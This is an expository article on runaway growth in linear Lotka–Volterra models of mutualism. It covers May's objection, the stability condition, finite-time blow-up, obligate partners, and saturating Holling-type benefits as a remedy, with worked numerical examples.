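# Runaway growth in Lotka–Volterra models of mutualism, and how saturating benefits and density limits stop it

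## Population growth, mutualism and May's objection

In a mutualism, two populations each increase the other's growth. Ecologists model mutualism, like competition and predation, with equations that track the density of each population over time. The simplest are the Lotka–Volterra models, which go back to work by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra in the 1920s. In these models, doubling the density of one species doubles its effect on the other. For predation, this produces populations that rise and fall in cycles, and for competition, it can lead one species to exclude the other. For mutualism, it can make both populations grow without limit, which nobody has observed. In 1976 the theoretical ecologist Robert May called such solutions silly, and much of the later theory of mutualism is an attempt to eliminate them.

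### A single population

A population grows when births outnumber deaths. Divide the difference by the number of individuals and you have the per-capita growth rate: births minus deaths, per individual, per unit of time. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that births and deaths are both proportional to the size of the population, which makes the per-capita rate a constant, r. With N for the density of the population (individuals per hectare, say), his argument becomes

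dN/dt = rN

where the left-hand side is the speed at which N changes. If r is above zero, this is exponential growth: the population multiplies by the same factor in every unit of time. With r = 1 the factor is about 2.7. A population that starts at a density of 0.01 reaches about 1.5 after five units of time and about 220 after ten.

Food and space run out long before such growth can go on for ever. In 1838 Pierre-François Verhulst added the simplest possible brake, a per-capita growth rate that falls in a straight line as the population gets denser:

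dN/dt = N(r − αN)

This is logistic growth. Here r now means only the per-capita growth rate of a population that is rare and alone. Self-limitation is the fall in per-capita growth rate as the population's own density rises, and α is its strength. *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues, 2013) likens α to friction. Growth stops when αN equals r, at the carrying capacity, N = r/α. With r = 1 and α = 1, the population settles at 1. The same population that reached 220 under exponential growth now reaches about 0.6 after five units of time and just under 1 after ten. If it starts at a density of 2, its per-capita growth rate is 1 − 2 = −1 and it shrinks back towards 1.

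Many textbooks write the logistic equation with a carrying capacity K, as dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K). The two versions agree when r is positive but differ when r is negative, as it is for a species that dies out on its own. If r = −1, K = 1 and the density is 2, then r and 1 − N/K are both negative, so the K version gives growth, which speeds up as the population gets larger. García-Algarra and colleagues credit Richard Levins with noticing this, and they point out that every model of mutualism built on the K version has the same problem. This is a good reason to keep r and α separate, since mutualists with a negative r are common enough that the theory should include them.

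### Two populations that help each other

Boucher, James and Keeler (1982), in *The Ecology of Mutualism*, define mutualism as an interaction between species that benefits both. They write it as +/+, competition as −/−, and predation as −/+. In pollination, the most familiar example, a bee gets nectar from a plant and carries the plant's pollen to another flower. In another mutualism, ants keep predators away from aphids and drink honeydew, the sugary liquid that aphids secrete. Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, report that about a third of crop production depends on animal pollinators and that nearly every species on Earth takes part in some mutualism.

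"Benefit" can refer to individuals or to populations, and the two can differ. Boucher and colleagues give the example of animals that eat fruit, destroying some seeds and dispersing others. Each seed is harmed or helped, while the net effect on the plant population may be positive or negative. Lotka–Volterra models deal only with populations, so in them two species benefit each other if more of either one makes the other grow faster. This is hard to establish in the field. Biologists had mostly identified mutualisms by describing what the partners exchange, and few had shown that both partners gained in fitness or population growth. Boucher and colleagues concluded that mutualism "may be everywhere, but its existence remains practically unproven."

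To put mutual benefit into the logistic equation, add one term for each partner:

dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − α₁N₁ + β₁N₂)

dN₂/dt = N₂(r₂ − α₂N₂ + β₂N₁)

The new quantity β, the benefit coefficient, is the increase in one population's per-capita growth rate for each unit of partner density when the partner is rare. This model assumes a "linear benefit", meaning that the increase per unit is the same at any partner density. The thousandth bee helps the plants as much as the first, so the benefit rises in proportion to partner density, without limit.

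The sign of r separates two kinds of mutualist. A facultative mutualist has r above zero and can persist without its partner, though at a lower density. Models of ants and aphids usually treat both partners as facultative. An obligate mutualist has r below zero and dies out without its partner. Many of the fungi that leaf-cutting ants cultivate seem to be obligate mutualists. Suppose a fungus has r = −0.5 and each unit of ant density adds 0.25 to its per-capita growth rate. The fungus cannot grow until ant density exceeds 2, even when it is too sparse to compete with itself for space. An obligate mutualist may have a facultative partner.

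To see where a pair of populations ends up, draw a chart with N₁ along the bottom and N₂ up the side, so that each point is a pair of densities. For each population, mark the points at which its per-capita growth rate is zero. In the linear model these points form a straight line, the zero-growth line (also called a nullcline or isocline). For population 1 it is

N₁ = (r₁ + β₁N₂)/α₁

A population increases on one side of such a line and decreases on the other (Mian, Billiard and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*). The two populations' lines cross at an equilibrium, where neither population changes.

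If every r and α is 1 and both benefit coefficients are 0.2, the lines cross where both densities are 1.25, a quarter higher than either population would reach alone. If population 1 then jumps to 1.5 and population 2 drops to 1.1, their per-capita growth rates become 1 − 1.5 + 0.22 = −0.28 and 1 − 1.1 + 0.3 = 0.2. The first shrinks, the second grows, and both head back to 1.25. An equilibrium is stable if both populations return to it after a small disturbance. The empty point, where both densities are zero, is also an equilibrium. It is unstable with two facultative partners, because a few individuals of either species are enough to start growth, but stable with two obligate partners, because small populations decline back to zero.

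### "Mutual aid" in 1935

The linear model of mutualism began as a model of competition. In the early 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew species of *Paramecium* and yeast together in the laboratory and fitted Lotka–Volterra equations to the results. In those equations each species lowers the other's growth, and Gause called the numbers that measure this effect "coefficients of the struggle for existence". In *Behavior of Mixed Populations and the Problem of Natural Selection*, Gause and Witt (1935) changed the sign of the effect from minus to plus, so that the equations described what they called "mutual aid" between a host and a symbiont, a species that lives in close association with it.

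Competition can only lower a population's per-capita growth rate below r − αN, so a population that starts below its carrying capacity never exceeds it. A mutualist raises the rate above r − αN, which lets the population grow past its carrying capacity. Whether that growth eventually stops depends on whether self-limitation outweighs the partner's benefit as both populations increase.

With strong enough help it cannot. In the example above, raise both benefit coefficients from 0.2 to 0.5 and the equilibrium moves from 1.25 to 2. At 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 the two zero-growth lines run parallel and never meet. From there on the populations have no joint equilibrium to settle at, and they grow without limit. (In general this happens to facultative partners once the two benefit coefficients, multiplied together, equal or exceed the product of the two self-limitation strengths.)

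According to Hale and Valdovinos, Gause and Witt recognized this problem, remarking that stronger aid raises the equilibrium densities of both species until they become infinite, and that infinite populations are obviously unreasonable. They also noted that experiments in microcosms, which are small, closed laboratory communities, suggested that interactions should weaken as the populations grow. The first analysis of the problem therefore already contained the remedy that most later theorists would adopt. It was narrower in scope than the equations above because it covered only facultative partners.

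Almost nobody followed up Gause and Witt's work. Hale and Valdovinos describe a pause of nearly forty years, during which the mathematics of competition and predation continued to develop. Vladimir Kostitzin, a Russian geophysicist who had moved to France and worked with Volterra, had written on the theory of mutualism at about the same time, and his work was also largely ignored. Even in 1982, Boucher and colleagues wrote that, apart from Kostitzin's book, ecological theory about mutualism dated only from the previous decade, which overlooks Gause and Witt.

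### What May wrote

May discussed the linear model in "Models for Two Interacting Populations", a chapter of *Theoretical Ecology*, the textbook he edited in 1976. He wrote that Lotka–Volterra models are "inadequate for even a first discussion of mutualism" because they tend to produce "silly solutions in which both populations undergo unbounded exponential growth", which he called "an orgy of mutual benefaction". According to May, even a minimally realistic model of mutualism must "allow for saturation in the magnitude of at least one" of the two benefits, meaning that the benefit levels off at some maximum as density rises.

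Later writers often misquote the phrase about the orgy, for instance by making it plural, and they tend to lose its context. *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* (2013) quotes the phrase correctly but cites May in 1981 as the source. García-Algarra and colleagues introduce a set of May's equations as the simplest model that avoids the orgy, but soon afterwards name unbounded growth as its major drawback.

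May claimed less than people sometimes attribute to him. He objected to a family of equations, and did not argue in this passage that mutualism itself is unstable in nature. He wrote that the equations "tend to" produce runaway growth, which allows for exceptions such as the weak mutualism that settles at 1.25. He also asked for a limit on only one of the two benefits, which can be enough. If the plants can gain only so much from bees, self-limitation holds the plants below some maximum density. The bees then receive only a finite benefit from the plants, so their own self-limitation stops their growth too.

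A realistic model of mutualism needs some limit on growth, but May went too far in requiring that limit to be in the benefits. Hale and Valdovinos describe more recent models in which both benefits stay linear and the populations still settle, because self-limitation becomes increasingly steep at high density.

Some ecologists also doubted that runaway growth was such a serious flaw. John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher, who analysed the linear model in more detail in 1978, thought the result was still ecologically informative, because two populations that grow without bound are not going extinct. They held that it is more useful to know whether populations persist than whether they return to equilibrium after a small disturbance. They had a point, since a model with runaway growth may correctly describe two species while they are rare. But it cannot predict the densities they will reach,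 so May's objection still holds for that purpose.

### The standing of mutualism in theory

May had also argued, from models of large communities with randomly chosen interactions, that mutualism destabilises the communities it occurs in. Boucher and colleagues report the inference that mutualism should therefore be rare, and they read most of the population models of the following years as, in part, replies to it. These models stabilised mutualism in several ways, including strong self-limitation and benefits that level off. Decades later, Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017) wrote that most successors of the Lotka–Volterra model still dealt with facultative partners and aimed to keep populations from increasing without bounds, which they described as a legacy of that model.

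The runaway result does not explain the long neglect of mutualism very well, because that neglect was already forty years old when May wrote, and theorists came back to the subject in the 1970s. At most, his verdict helped to establish mutualism's reputation as the awkward case beside competition and predation.

Hale and Valdovinos also point to two older causes. Biologists have used "symbiosis", "facilitation" and "cooperation" for overlapping sets of interactions, and species help each other in many different ways. One equation for eating covers a great many cases of predation, but no comparable equation covers pollination, parasite removal and the supply of nitrogen together.

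Boucher and colleagues suggested that biologists avoided the topic because it was associated with the left, above all with the anarchist Peter Kropotkin, whose *Mutual Aid* was a best-seller after 1902. They offered this as a hypothesis for historians, and their evidence is mostly a few biographies.

In *Moving beyond the “Diversity Paradox”*, Simha, Pardo-De la Hoz and Carley (2022) surveyed the 100 most cited recent ecology articles on species diversity and coexistence, and found that 30 opened by presenting diversity as an unsolved puzzle. Diversity is a puzzle only if one expects competitors to drive each other out. The survey therefore shows how firmly competition remains the starting point, though it does not directly measure the neglect of mutualism.

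Because of May's objection, anyone who models mutualism should first test whether the populations grow without limit, which they do not do when the mutual benefit is weak. If they do, the modeller has to choose whether to limit the benefit or the density of each population, and then check that choice against measurements from real mutualisms. The test also has to cover many partners, because a limit that is sufficient for two species may not be sufficient for fifty. The same questions arise when the two partners are humans and AI.

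## Testing whether linear mutual benefit runs away

The populations of two facultative partners settle if α₁α₂, the product of their self-limitation strengths, exceeds β₁β₂, the product of their benefit coefficients. Otherwise, they grow without limit. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect the densities at which the populations settle, but not whether they settle. A pair with an obligate partner needs a second check, because an obligate partner can also die out.

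### Finding the equilibrium

The linear model is

dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − α₁N₁ + β₁N₂)

dN₂/dt = N₂(r₂ − α₂N₂ + β₂N₁)

Setting each bracket to zero gives the two zero-growth lines:

α₁N₁ = r₁ + β₁N₂

α₂N₂ = r₂ + β₂N₁

On the chart of the two densities, population 1's line starts on the horizontal axis at r₁/α₁, its carrying capacity, and rises with slope α₁/β₁. Population 2's line starts on the vertical axis at r₂/α₂ and rises with slope β₂/α₂. Without mutualism, the first line would be vertical and the second horizontal; the benefits tilt them towards each other. If both partners are facultative, the lines meet at positive densities only if the first is steeper than the second, which requires α₁/β₁ > β₂/α₂, or equivalently α₁α₂ > β₁β₂.

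To find the crossing point, take N₂ = (r₂ + β₂N₁)/α₂ from the second line and put it into the first. Multiplying through by α₂ gives

α₁α₂N₁ = r₁α₂ + β₁r₂ + β₁β₂N₁

and collecting the N₁ terms gives

N₁* = (r₁α₂ + β₁r₂)/(α₁α₂ − β₁β₂)

N₂* = (r₂α₁ + β₂r₁)/(α₁α₂ − β₁β₂)

For facultative partners both numerators are positive, so the signs of the equilibrium populations depend only on the sign of the denominator. When β₁β₂ is the larger product, both populations are negative. Graves, Peckham and Pastor (2006), in *A 2D Differential Equations Model for Mutualism*, follow the crossing point as the benefits get stronger. Once the lines have passed parallel, they cross at negative population sizes, which are impossible.

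The same condition comes out of following the help around a loop. Suppose someone adds one unit of density to population 1. The density at which population 2 settles rises by β₂/α₂, and this extra density raises population 1 by β₁/α₁ times as much. One trip round the loop has turned 1 unit into

g = β₁β₂/(α₁α₂)

units. The next trip adds g², the one after that g³, and so on. If g is below 1, the total is finite, 1/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, the additions never die down.

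Whether growth runs away depends only on the product of the two benefits, so one benefit can be very strong if the other is weak enough. If every r and α is 1, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 0.3, population 1 gains twice as much from each unit of its partner as it loses to each unit of its own crowding. The populations still settle at 7.5 and 3.25, because β₁β₂ is only 0.6. *Mutualisms*, a chapter of an online ecology textbook, uses a simpler rule, in which populations become infinite if the benefit is greater than the species' negative effect on itself. This rule is correct when the two partners are alike, but it would wrongly predict runaway growth for this pair.

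### Stability near the equilibrium and far from it

An equilibrium may exist without being stable, so the test has a second half. Let x and y be small departures of the two populations from N₁* and N₂*. To a first approximation they change as

dx/dt = N₁*(−α₁x + β₁y)

dy/dt = N₂*(β₂x − α₂y)

Both departures shrink to zero if the sum of the two self-effects, −α₁N₁* − α₂N₂*, is negative and the determinant, N₁*N₂*(α₁α₂ − β₁β₂), is positive. The sum is always negative. The determinant is positive when α₁α₂ > β₁β₂, which is the same inequality as in the previous step. For facultative partners, the joint equilibrium is therefore stable whenever it exists.

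Two populations that follow the equations above also approach equilibrium without cycling. Boucher and colleagues reported that Lotka–Volterra mutualisms with stable equilibria tend to oscillate out of phase, but that cannot happen here. Oscillation requires one population to increase the other's growth while the other reduces its growth, as with prey and predators, whereas mutualists increase each other's growth. Graves and colleagues prove that periodic cycles are impossible at positive densities in this model and a wider family of mutualism models. Mian and colleagues show, with almost no assumptions about the shape of the benefit, that limit cycles (self-sustaining oscillations) cannot arise locally if each species always helps the other, though they can if the interaction becomes parasitic at some densities.

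All this concerns small disturbances. In 1979 B. S. Goh showed that in Lotka–Volterra models of mutualism the size of the disturbance does not matter. If an equilibrium with both species present is stable to small disturbances, the populations reach it from any pair of starting densities above zero. For two species the proof is short. For each population define

h = N − N* − N* ln(N/N*)

which is zero at the equilibrium density and positive everywhere else. Then combine the two as D = β₂h₁ + β₁h₂. With x and y now standing for departures of any size, the model's equations give

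dD/dt = −(α₁β₂x² − 2β₁β₂xy + α₂β₁y²)

When α₁α₂ > β₁β₂, the bracket is positive for every x and y except at the equilibrium. D therefore keeps falling until both populations are at N₁* and N₂*, where D has its only minimum.

Goh's result is strong because in many population models, local stability does not guarantee that populations will return to equilibrium after a large disturbance. Parshad, Bhowmick and colleagues (2015), in *Finite time Blow up in a population model with competitive interference*, re-examined a predator–prey model whose equilibrium, with prey at 10 and predators at 9.9, earlier work had described as globally stable. The populations returned to this equilibrium when both started at 13, but when both started at 14, the predators shot up towards infinity shortly after time 20. In the linear mutualism model, by contrast, a pair either settles at its joint equilibrium from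 any starting sizes or, if β₁β₂ is too large, has no stable joint equilibrium.

### How fast the runaway goes

Take two identical facultative partners with r = α = 1 and a shared benefit coefficient β. The equilibrium formula reduces to 1/(1 − β), which is why the density climbed so steeply in the earlier example as β approached 1. If the two start at equal densities they stay equal, and one equation describes both:

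dN/dt = N(1 + (β − 1)N)

At β = 1 the second term vanishes, leaving dN/dt = N, which is exponential growth. The partner's help exactly cancels self-limitation, so each population grows as if it had unlimited food and space.

At β = 1.2 the equation is dN/dt = N(1 + 0.2N), and now the per-capita growth rate itself rises with density. Starting from a density of 1, the solution is

N(t) = 5eᵗ/(6 − eᵗ)

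The denominator reaches zero when eᵗ = 6, at time ln 6, or about 1.8, and the density becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this blow-up in finite time.

| Time | Density at β = 0.9 | Density at β = 1 | Density at β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 15 |
| 1.7 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 52 |
| 1.79 | 4.0 | 6.0 | about 2,800 |
| 1.8 | 4.0 | 6.0 | no solution |

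Exponential growth doubles a population at regular intervals, so the population stays finite at any finite time. In the last column, once the population is large, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

A lower starting density or a slightly weaker benefit only delays the blow-up. When the species start at the same density N₀, blow-up occurs at time ln(1 + 1/((β − 1)N₀)) for any β above 1. This is 6.2 time units for β = 1.2 and a starting density of 0.01, and 4.6 for β = 1.01 and a starting density of 1.

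The runaway is usually called exponential. May used the word, and *Mutualisms* also compares the strong case with exponential growth. Growth is exponential in the borderline case, but faster than that in the strong case. Exponential growth is unrealistic because resources would have to last forever for each individual to keep reproducing at the same modest rate. In the strong case, the rate itself becomes impossible. At β = 1.2 and a density of 2,800, each individual's growth rate is about 570 times what it would be alone and uncrowded, which no organism could reach even with unlimited food and space.

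This can also happen when the partners differ. When β₁β₂ exceeds α₁α₂, there are ratios of N₂ to N₁, between α₁/β₁ and β₂/α₂, at which each population gains more from its partner than it loses to its own crowding. If the populations grow while keeping such a ratio, both per-capita growth rates rise. *Blow-up in a network mutualistic model* (Liu, Chen and Tian, 2020) uses this to prove blow-up for species that move between sites on a network. The proof constructs a smaller pair of populations that keeps to one of these ratios. Apart from movement, the pair follows an equation of the same form as the equal-density equation above, dw/dt = w(a + bw). The smaller pair reaches infinity in finite time, so the model's actual populations, which never fall below it, do too. The proof requires growth rates that are high enough relative to the speed of movement.

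Lin (2002), in *Blowup Estimates for a Mutualistic Model in Ecology*, studies populations that spread through a habitat with lethal edges. Weak benefits also keep densities bounded there, while strong ones can make them infinite at some finite time T. Lin's own contribution is to show how fast this happens. In a one-dimensional habitat, the peak densities of both species grow in proportion to 1/(T − t) and become infinite at the same moment. The density in the example at β = 1.2 grows in the same way and is close to 5/(T − t) as t approaches T.

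Parshad and colleagues cite Stuart and Floater, who showed that numerical methods with a fixed time step fail to find the blow-up time T. Such a method can step past T and continue. A modeller might easily miss the blow-up when using the sample code in *Mutualisms*, which varies the benefit coefficients from zero to twice the strength of self-limitation, requests densities up to time 200, and hides the solver's warnings. At the strongest benefit setting, with both populations starting near 10, the exact solution becomes infinite at time ln 2, about 0.7.

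### Facultative and obligate partners

In 1978, John Vandermeer and Douglas Boucher worked out what happens when one or both partners are obligate. They found eight cases, four with weak mutualism (α₁α₂ > β₁β₂) and four with strong mutualism (α₁α₂ < β₁β₂). Graves and colleagues later mapped the same cases by varying r₁ and r₂ while holding the other coefficients fixed.

| Pair | Weak mutualism | Strong mutualism |
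|---|---|---|
| Both facultative | Both settle at the joint equilibrium | Both run away |
| One facultative; the obligate partner can grow when the other is at its carrying capacity | Both settle at the joint equilibrium | Both run away |
| One facultative; the obligate partner cannot grow when the other is at its carrying capacity | The obligate partner dies out | Above a threshold both run away; below it the obligate partner dies out |
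| Both obligate | Both die out | Above a threshold both run away; below it both die out |

The two middle rows depend on the extra check. For example, suppose population 1 is facultative (r₁ = 1), population 2 is obligate (r₂ = −0.5), and both self-limitation strengths are 1. Alone, population 1 settles at a density of 1, which adds β₂ to population 2's per-capita growth rate. Population 2 can therefore grow from low numbers if β₂ is above 0.5. With β₁ = β₂ = 0.6, the populations settle at densities of about 1.09 and 0.16. If β₂ falls to 0.4, population 2 dies out and population 1 settles at 1.

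In the next case, the facultative partner's benefit is much stronger, with β₁ = 3. With β₂ = 0.6, the pair runs away from any start. With β₂ = 0.4, β₁β₂ is 1.2, so the mutualism still counts as strong, but the obligate partner cannot increase from low numbers. There is an equilibrium at 2.5 and 0.5, but it is a saddle, which the populations approach from some directions and leave in others. A threshold curve runs through the saddle. Pairs that start above the curve run away, while in pairs that start below it the obligate partner declines to zero.

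Two obligate partners with weak mutualism always die out, because neither gains enough from the other to offset its own losses. With strong mutualism, they die out if they start below a threshold and grow without limit if they start above it. For example, if both growth rates are −1, both self-limitation strengths are 1 and both benefits are 1.2, the saddle point lies where both densities are 5. Populations that start at 4 each decline toward zero, while those that start at 6 each reach infinite density at time ln 6.

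The bottom row shows a more serious defect than the runaway between facultative partners. Lichens are partnerships of a fungus with algae or cyanobacteria, and according to Graves and colleagues, some pair two obligate partners. In the linear model, such a pair can die out or grow without limit, but no choice of coefficients lets it persist at a finite density. More generally, they note that the model can produce either stable coexistence or a threshold below which the partners collapse, but never both for the same coefficients. A model of obligate mutualists needs both, because their populations can collapse when rare but do not grow forever when common.

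### Two defences of the linear model

The first defence, from Vandermeer and Boucher, is that two species in runaway growth at least persist. In 1982, Boucher and colleagues went further and concluded that the usual stability criteria are "probably irrelevant to existence in the real world", since both species persist indefinitely in some models of mutualism without a stable equilibrium.

"Indefinitely" is literally wrong for strong mutualism, because the solutions stop existing at a finite time. It matters more whether the species would still persist once something limits growth. Two facultative partners would, but this is clear without a model of mutualism, since either species can persist alone. An obligate species that can grow from low numbers when its partner is at carrying capacity would also persist, whether the mutualism is weak or strong, so its persistence does not depend on runaway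 growth.

So the defence matters most for pairs with a threshold, but it can fail for them. In the earlier example of two obligate partners with a threshold at 5, the benefit might rise in proportion to partner density only up to a maximum. In the linear model, each population at the threshold receives a benefit of 1.2 × 5 = 6, just enough to offset its losses of 1 and its crowding of 5. If the maximum is 10, pairs that start at equal densities above 5 persist and settle at 9. If the maximum is 3, the benefit can never offset both losses and crowding, and the pair dies out from every starting point. The linear model predicts runaway growth above the threshold in both cases. That prediction is a reliable sign of persistence only if the benefit stays roughly linear up to the threshold, which a modeller has to establish from data.

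The second defence is that the linear model is an approximation for low densities, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Graves and colleagues show this for their own model, in which the benefit rises towards its maximum in proportion to 1 − e^(−kN), where N is the partner's density and k sets how quickly the benefit levels off. When densities and growth rates are close to zero, this model reduces to the Lotka–Volterra equations.

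A straight line with the same initial slope overstates the benefit by about 5% at a partner density of 0.1/k, by 58% at 1/k, and by about 130% at 2/k. The linear model is therefore sound as long as partner density stays well below 1/k. Within that range, it can show whether a rare species will increase, and it can locate an equilibrium that is also at low density.

A linear approximation cannot establish runaway growth, because such growth takes the populations out of the range in which the approximation holds, and does so quickly when it is super-exponential. The approximation is therefore defensible only for weak mutualism and the early stages of strong mutualism. The linear form is still standard in work on large communities, and *The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems* (2026) notes that mutualism drives unbounded growth in those models.

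### Common mistakes

A pair can pass the test and still have an absurd equilibrium. With β = 0.99, two identical partners settle at a hundred times their carrying capacity. The usual stability calculation does not reveal this problem. If both populations start slightly too high or too low by the same amount, they return to equilibrium at a rate of 1 per unit of time, whether β is 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99. If one starts too high and the other too low, the rate rises with β, from 3 to 19 to 199, so the most implausible equilibrium appears the most stable. The equilibrium is also extremely sensitive to measurement error. If β is estimated as 0.95 ± 0.05, the equilibrium could be anywhere from 10 times the carrying capacity to infinity. Before trusting a stable equilibrium, one should check that it lies within the range of densities at which the benefit has been measured.

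Negative carrying capacities can cause a different kind of error. Vandermeer and Boucher gave obligate mutualists a carrying capacity of zero or less, which follows from K = r/α when r is zero or negative. Hale and Valdovinos interpret a negative value as the drawdown that mutualism has to overcome before the population can persist. A negative K is harmless in the expression r(1 − N/K) as long as r is also negative. With r = −0.5 and K = −0.5, the expression becomes −0.5 − N, and crowding lowers growth as it should. If only r or only K is negative, crowding raises growth.

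*Mutualisms* contains a related error. Its equations multiply the whole bracket by r:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁N₁ + β₁N₂)

To describe an obligate mutualist, the chapter makes r negative. This reverses the sign of every term in the bracket, so a population's own density helps it and its partner harms it. The chapter reports an unstable equilibrium that repels the populations in every direction and leads to the loss of one species, but that equilibrium comes from the reversed signs. If r does not multiply the other terms, two weakly mutualistic obligate partners have no equilibrium at which both survive, and both die out. The chapter also concludes that only weak facultative mutualisms are stable, which leaves out facultative–obligate pairs like the one that settles at 1.09 and 0.16.

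Graves and colleagues found a fault in a widely cited model that Dean published in 1983, in which each partner raises the other's carrying capacity towards a maximum. The model divides by carrying capacity, so as a carrying capacity passes through zero, a singularity (a point where the equations break down) moves into the region of positive densities. The model then gives wrong answers when either partner is obligate. Graves and colleagues avoid this in their own model by applying the benefit to the growth rate instead.

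Finally, the inequality is easy to write backwards. One published account of the model, otherwise correct, gives β₁β₂ > α₁α₂ as the condition for a stable equilibrium. Hale and Valdovinos make a similar mistake in a figure caption, which says that two obligate partners have a threshold when benefits are weak and are certain to go extinct when benefits are strong. Their main text has this the right way round. Setting both benefits to zero exposes either mistake, because two facultative species that do nothing for each other must settle at their carrying capacities, and two obligate ones must die out.

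## Making the benefit saturate

In the linear model, a bee's gain from more flowers has no limit. But a real bee has to land on each flower and collect the nectar before it can look for another, so it can only visit so many in a day. In the 1950s, ecologists worked out how the same limit affects predators, and in 1989 the ecologist David Wright applied their reasoning to mutualists.

### A forager's time budget

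Suppose a bee forages for a time T and makes M visits. Each visit takes a handling time h, which leaves T − hM for searching. While it searches, the bee covers ground at a rate a, the search rate. If N is the density of flowers, it finds aN flowers per unit of searching time, so

M = aN(T − hM)

M is on both sides because every visit uses up time that the bee could have spent finding the next flower. Solving for the number of visits per unit of time gives

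M/T = aN/(1 + ahN)

If each encounter adds b to the bee's births minus deaths, the benefit to its per-capita growth rate is

abN/(1 + ahN)

Say a bee searches a tenth of a square metre per second and spends ten seconds on each flower. With one flower per square metre, it makes 3 visits a minute. Ten times as many flowers raise this to about 5.5, and a hundred times as many to about 5.9. The bee can never exceed 6, because six visits take a full minute even with no time spent searching.

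When flowers are scarce, the benefit is close to abN, so ab is the benefit coefficient β of the linear model. When flowers are abundant, the benefit approaches b/h. It reaches half that maximum when N = 1/(ah).

The algebra comes from the entomologist C. S. Holling. Deng's *Lecture Notes on Predation Functional Forms* sets out Holling's derivation for a single predator. *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* (2018) recounts how Holling tested the idea on a person searching for discs, who put each disc aside before looking for the next. Ecologists call the resulting curve a type II functional response. It has the same shape as the curve that Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten published in 1913 for enzymes, which also cannot take on a new molecule while still processing the last one.

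The derivation does not depend on satiety, although *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* attributes the levelling-off to it. A bee that never got full would still level off at 1/h visits per unit of time. Dawes and Souza (2013), in *A derivation of Holling's type I, II and III functional responses*, say the argument concerns how a predator divides its time between searching and handling. The derivation also requires the density N to stay fixed during the time T, so it does not apply if the foragers strip the flowers faster than the plants replace them.

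Both a and h can in principle be measured. *Global analysis of a predator-prey model with variable predator search rate* (2019) derives a from the predator's movement. A predator that can instantly search a disc around itself covers new ground at a rate that depends on its speed and the disc's radius, so the largest plausible speed and radius give an upper bound on a.

### Wright's model

Wright replaced the linear benefit with this curve in both equations:

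dN₁/dt = N₁(r₁ − α₁N₁ + a₁b₁N₂/(1 + a₁h₁N₂))

dN₂/dt = N₂(r₂ − α₂N₂ + a₂b₂N₁/(1 + a₂h₂N₁))

The proof that these populations stay bounded takes two lines. However many partners there are, the benefit to either population stays below b/h, so its per-capita growth rate stays below

r + b/h − αN

This is negative once N exceeds (r + b/h)/α. However strong the mutualism is, a population that starts above that density shrinks until it is below it, and one that starts below can never cross it.

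The proof uses self-limitation as well as saturation, because with α = 0 a population could still grow exponentially at a rate up to r + b/h. Johnson and Amarasekare (2013) point out that in Wright's model, as in most others, this self-limitation comes from competition for background resources unrelated to the mutualism.

Now take the pair from the runaway example, two identical facultative partners with r = α = 1 and β = 1.2, and let the benefit level off as 1.2N/(1 + 0.1N). The maximum benefit b/h is 12, so neither population can stay above 13. They settle where

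1 − N + 1.2N/(1 + 0.1N) = 0

Multiplying out gives N² − 3N − 10 = 0, whose only positive solution is N = 5. At that density, each population gets a benefit of 4, which together with r = 1 offsets the crowding of 5.

Stability depends on the same inequality as in the linear model, with β replaced by the marginal benefit, the extra growth from one more unit of partner density at the equilibrium. This is the slope of the benefit curve, 1.2/(1 + 0.1N)², which falls from 1.2 at N = 0 to 0.53 at N = 5. Self-limitation is still 1, so an extra unit of density in one species adds 0.53 units to its partner, which in turn adds 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.28 units to the first species. Because this is less than the original unit, the disturbance dies away. Starting from a density of 1, the linear pair reaches infinity just before time 1.8. The saturating pair has reached 4.3 by then, and 4.95 by time 3.

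A chart of the two densities shows why saturation prevents runaway growth however strong the benefit is. Population 1's zero-growth line still starts at its carrying capacity, but it now curves upwards until it is nearly vertical, because beyond some point extra partners hardly raise the density population 1 can reach. Population 2's line flattens out for the same reason. If both partners are facultative, the lines must cross, and they cross only once because each bends steadily in one direction.

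Saturation also lowers the densities of pairs that would otherwise settle at unrealistically high levels, even though they don't grow without limit. The table gives the equilibrium densities of identical partners with r = α = 1 at two values of ah, which sets how early the benefit levels off.

| Initial slope β | Linear benefit | Saturating, ah = 0.01 | Saturating, ah = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
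| 0.9 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 1 | runaway | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| 1.2 | runaway | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | runaway | 102 | 11.8 |

The equilibrium in the last column changes smoothly as β passes 1. An estimate of β = 0.95 ± 0.05 puts it between 3.2 and 3.7, whereas the same estimate put the linear model's equilibrium anywhere from 10 to infinity.

The table also shows that, with β = 2, a tenfold change in ah moves the equilibrium from about 12 to about 102. Any positive handling time makes the model bounded, but a very small one gives a bound that no real population would come near. So a modeller who adds a saturating term can trust the resulting equilibrium only if the density at which the benefit levels off comes from data.

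### One saturating benefit is enough

May asked for saturation in at least one of the two benefits. To check this, let population 1's benefit saturate as before and leave population 2's benefit linear, with a coefficient of 1.2:

1 − N₁ + 1.2N₂/(1 + 0.1N₂) = 0

1 − N₂ + 1.2N₁ = 0

The populations settle at about 6.7 and 9.0. Population 1 still cannot stay above 13, however large population 2 becomes. Population 2 therefore never gets a benefit of more than 1.2 × 13 = 15.6 for long, and its self-limitation keeps it below 16.6. The equilibrium is stable because the product of the two marginal benefits, 0.33 and 1.2, is 0.40, which is less than 1.

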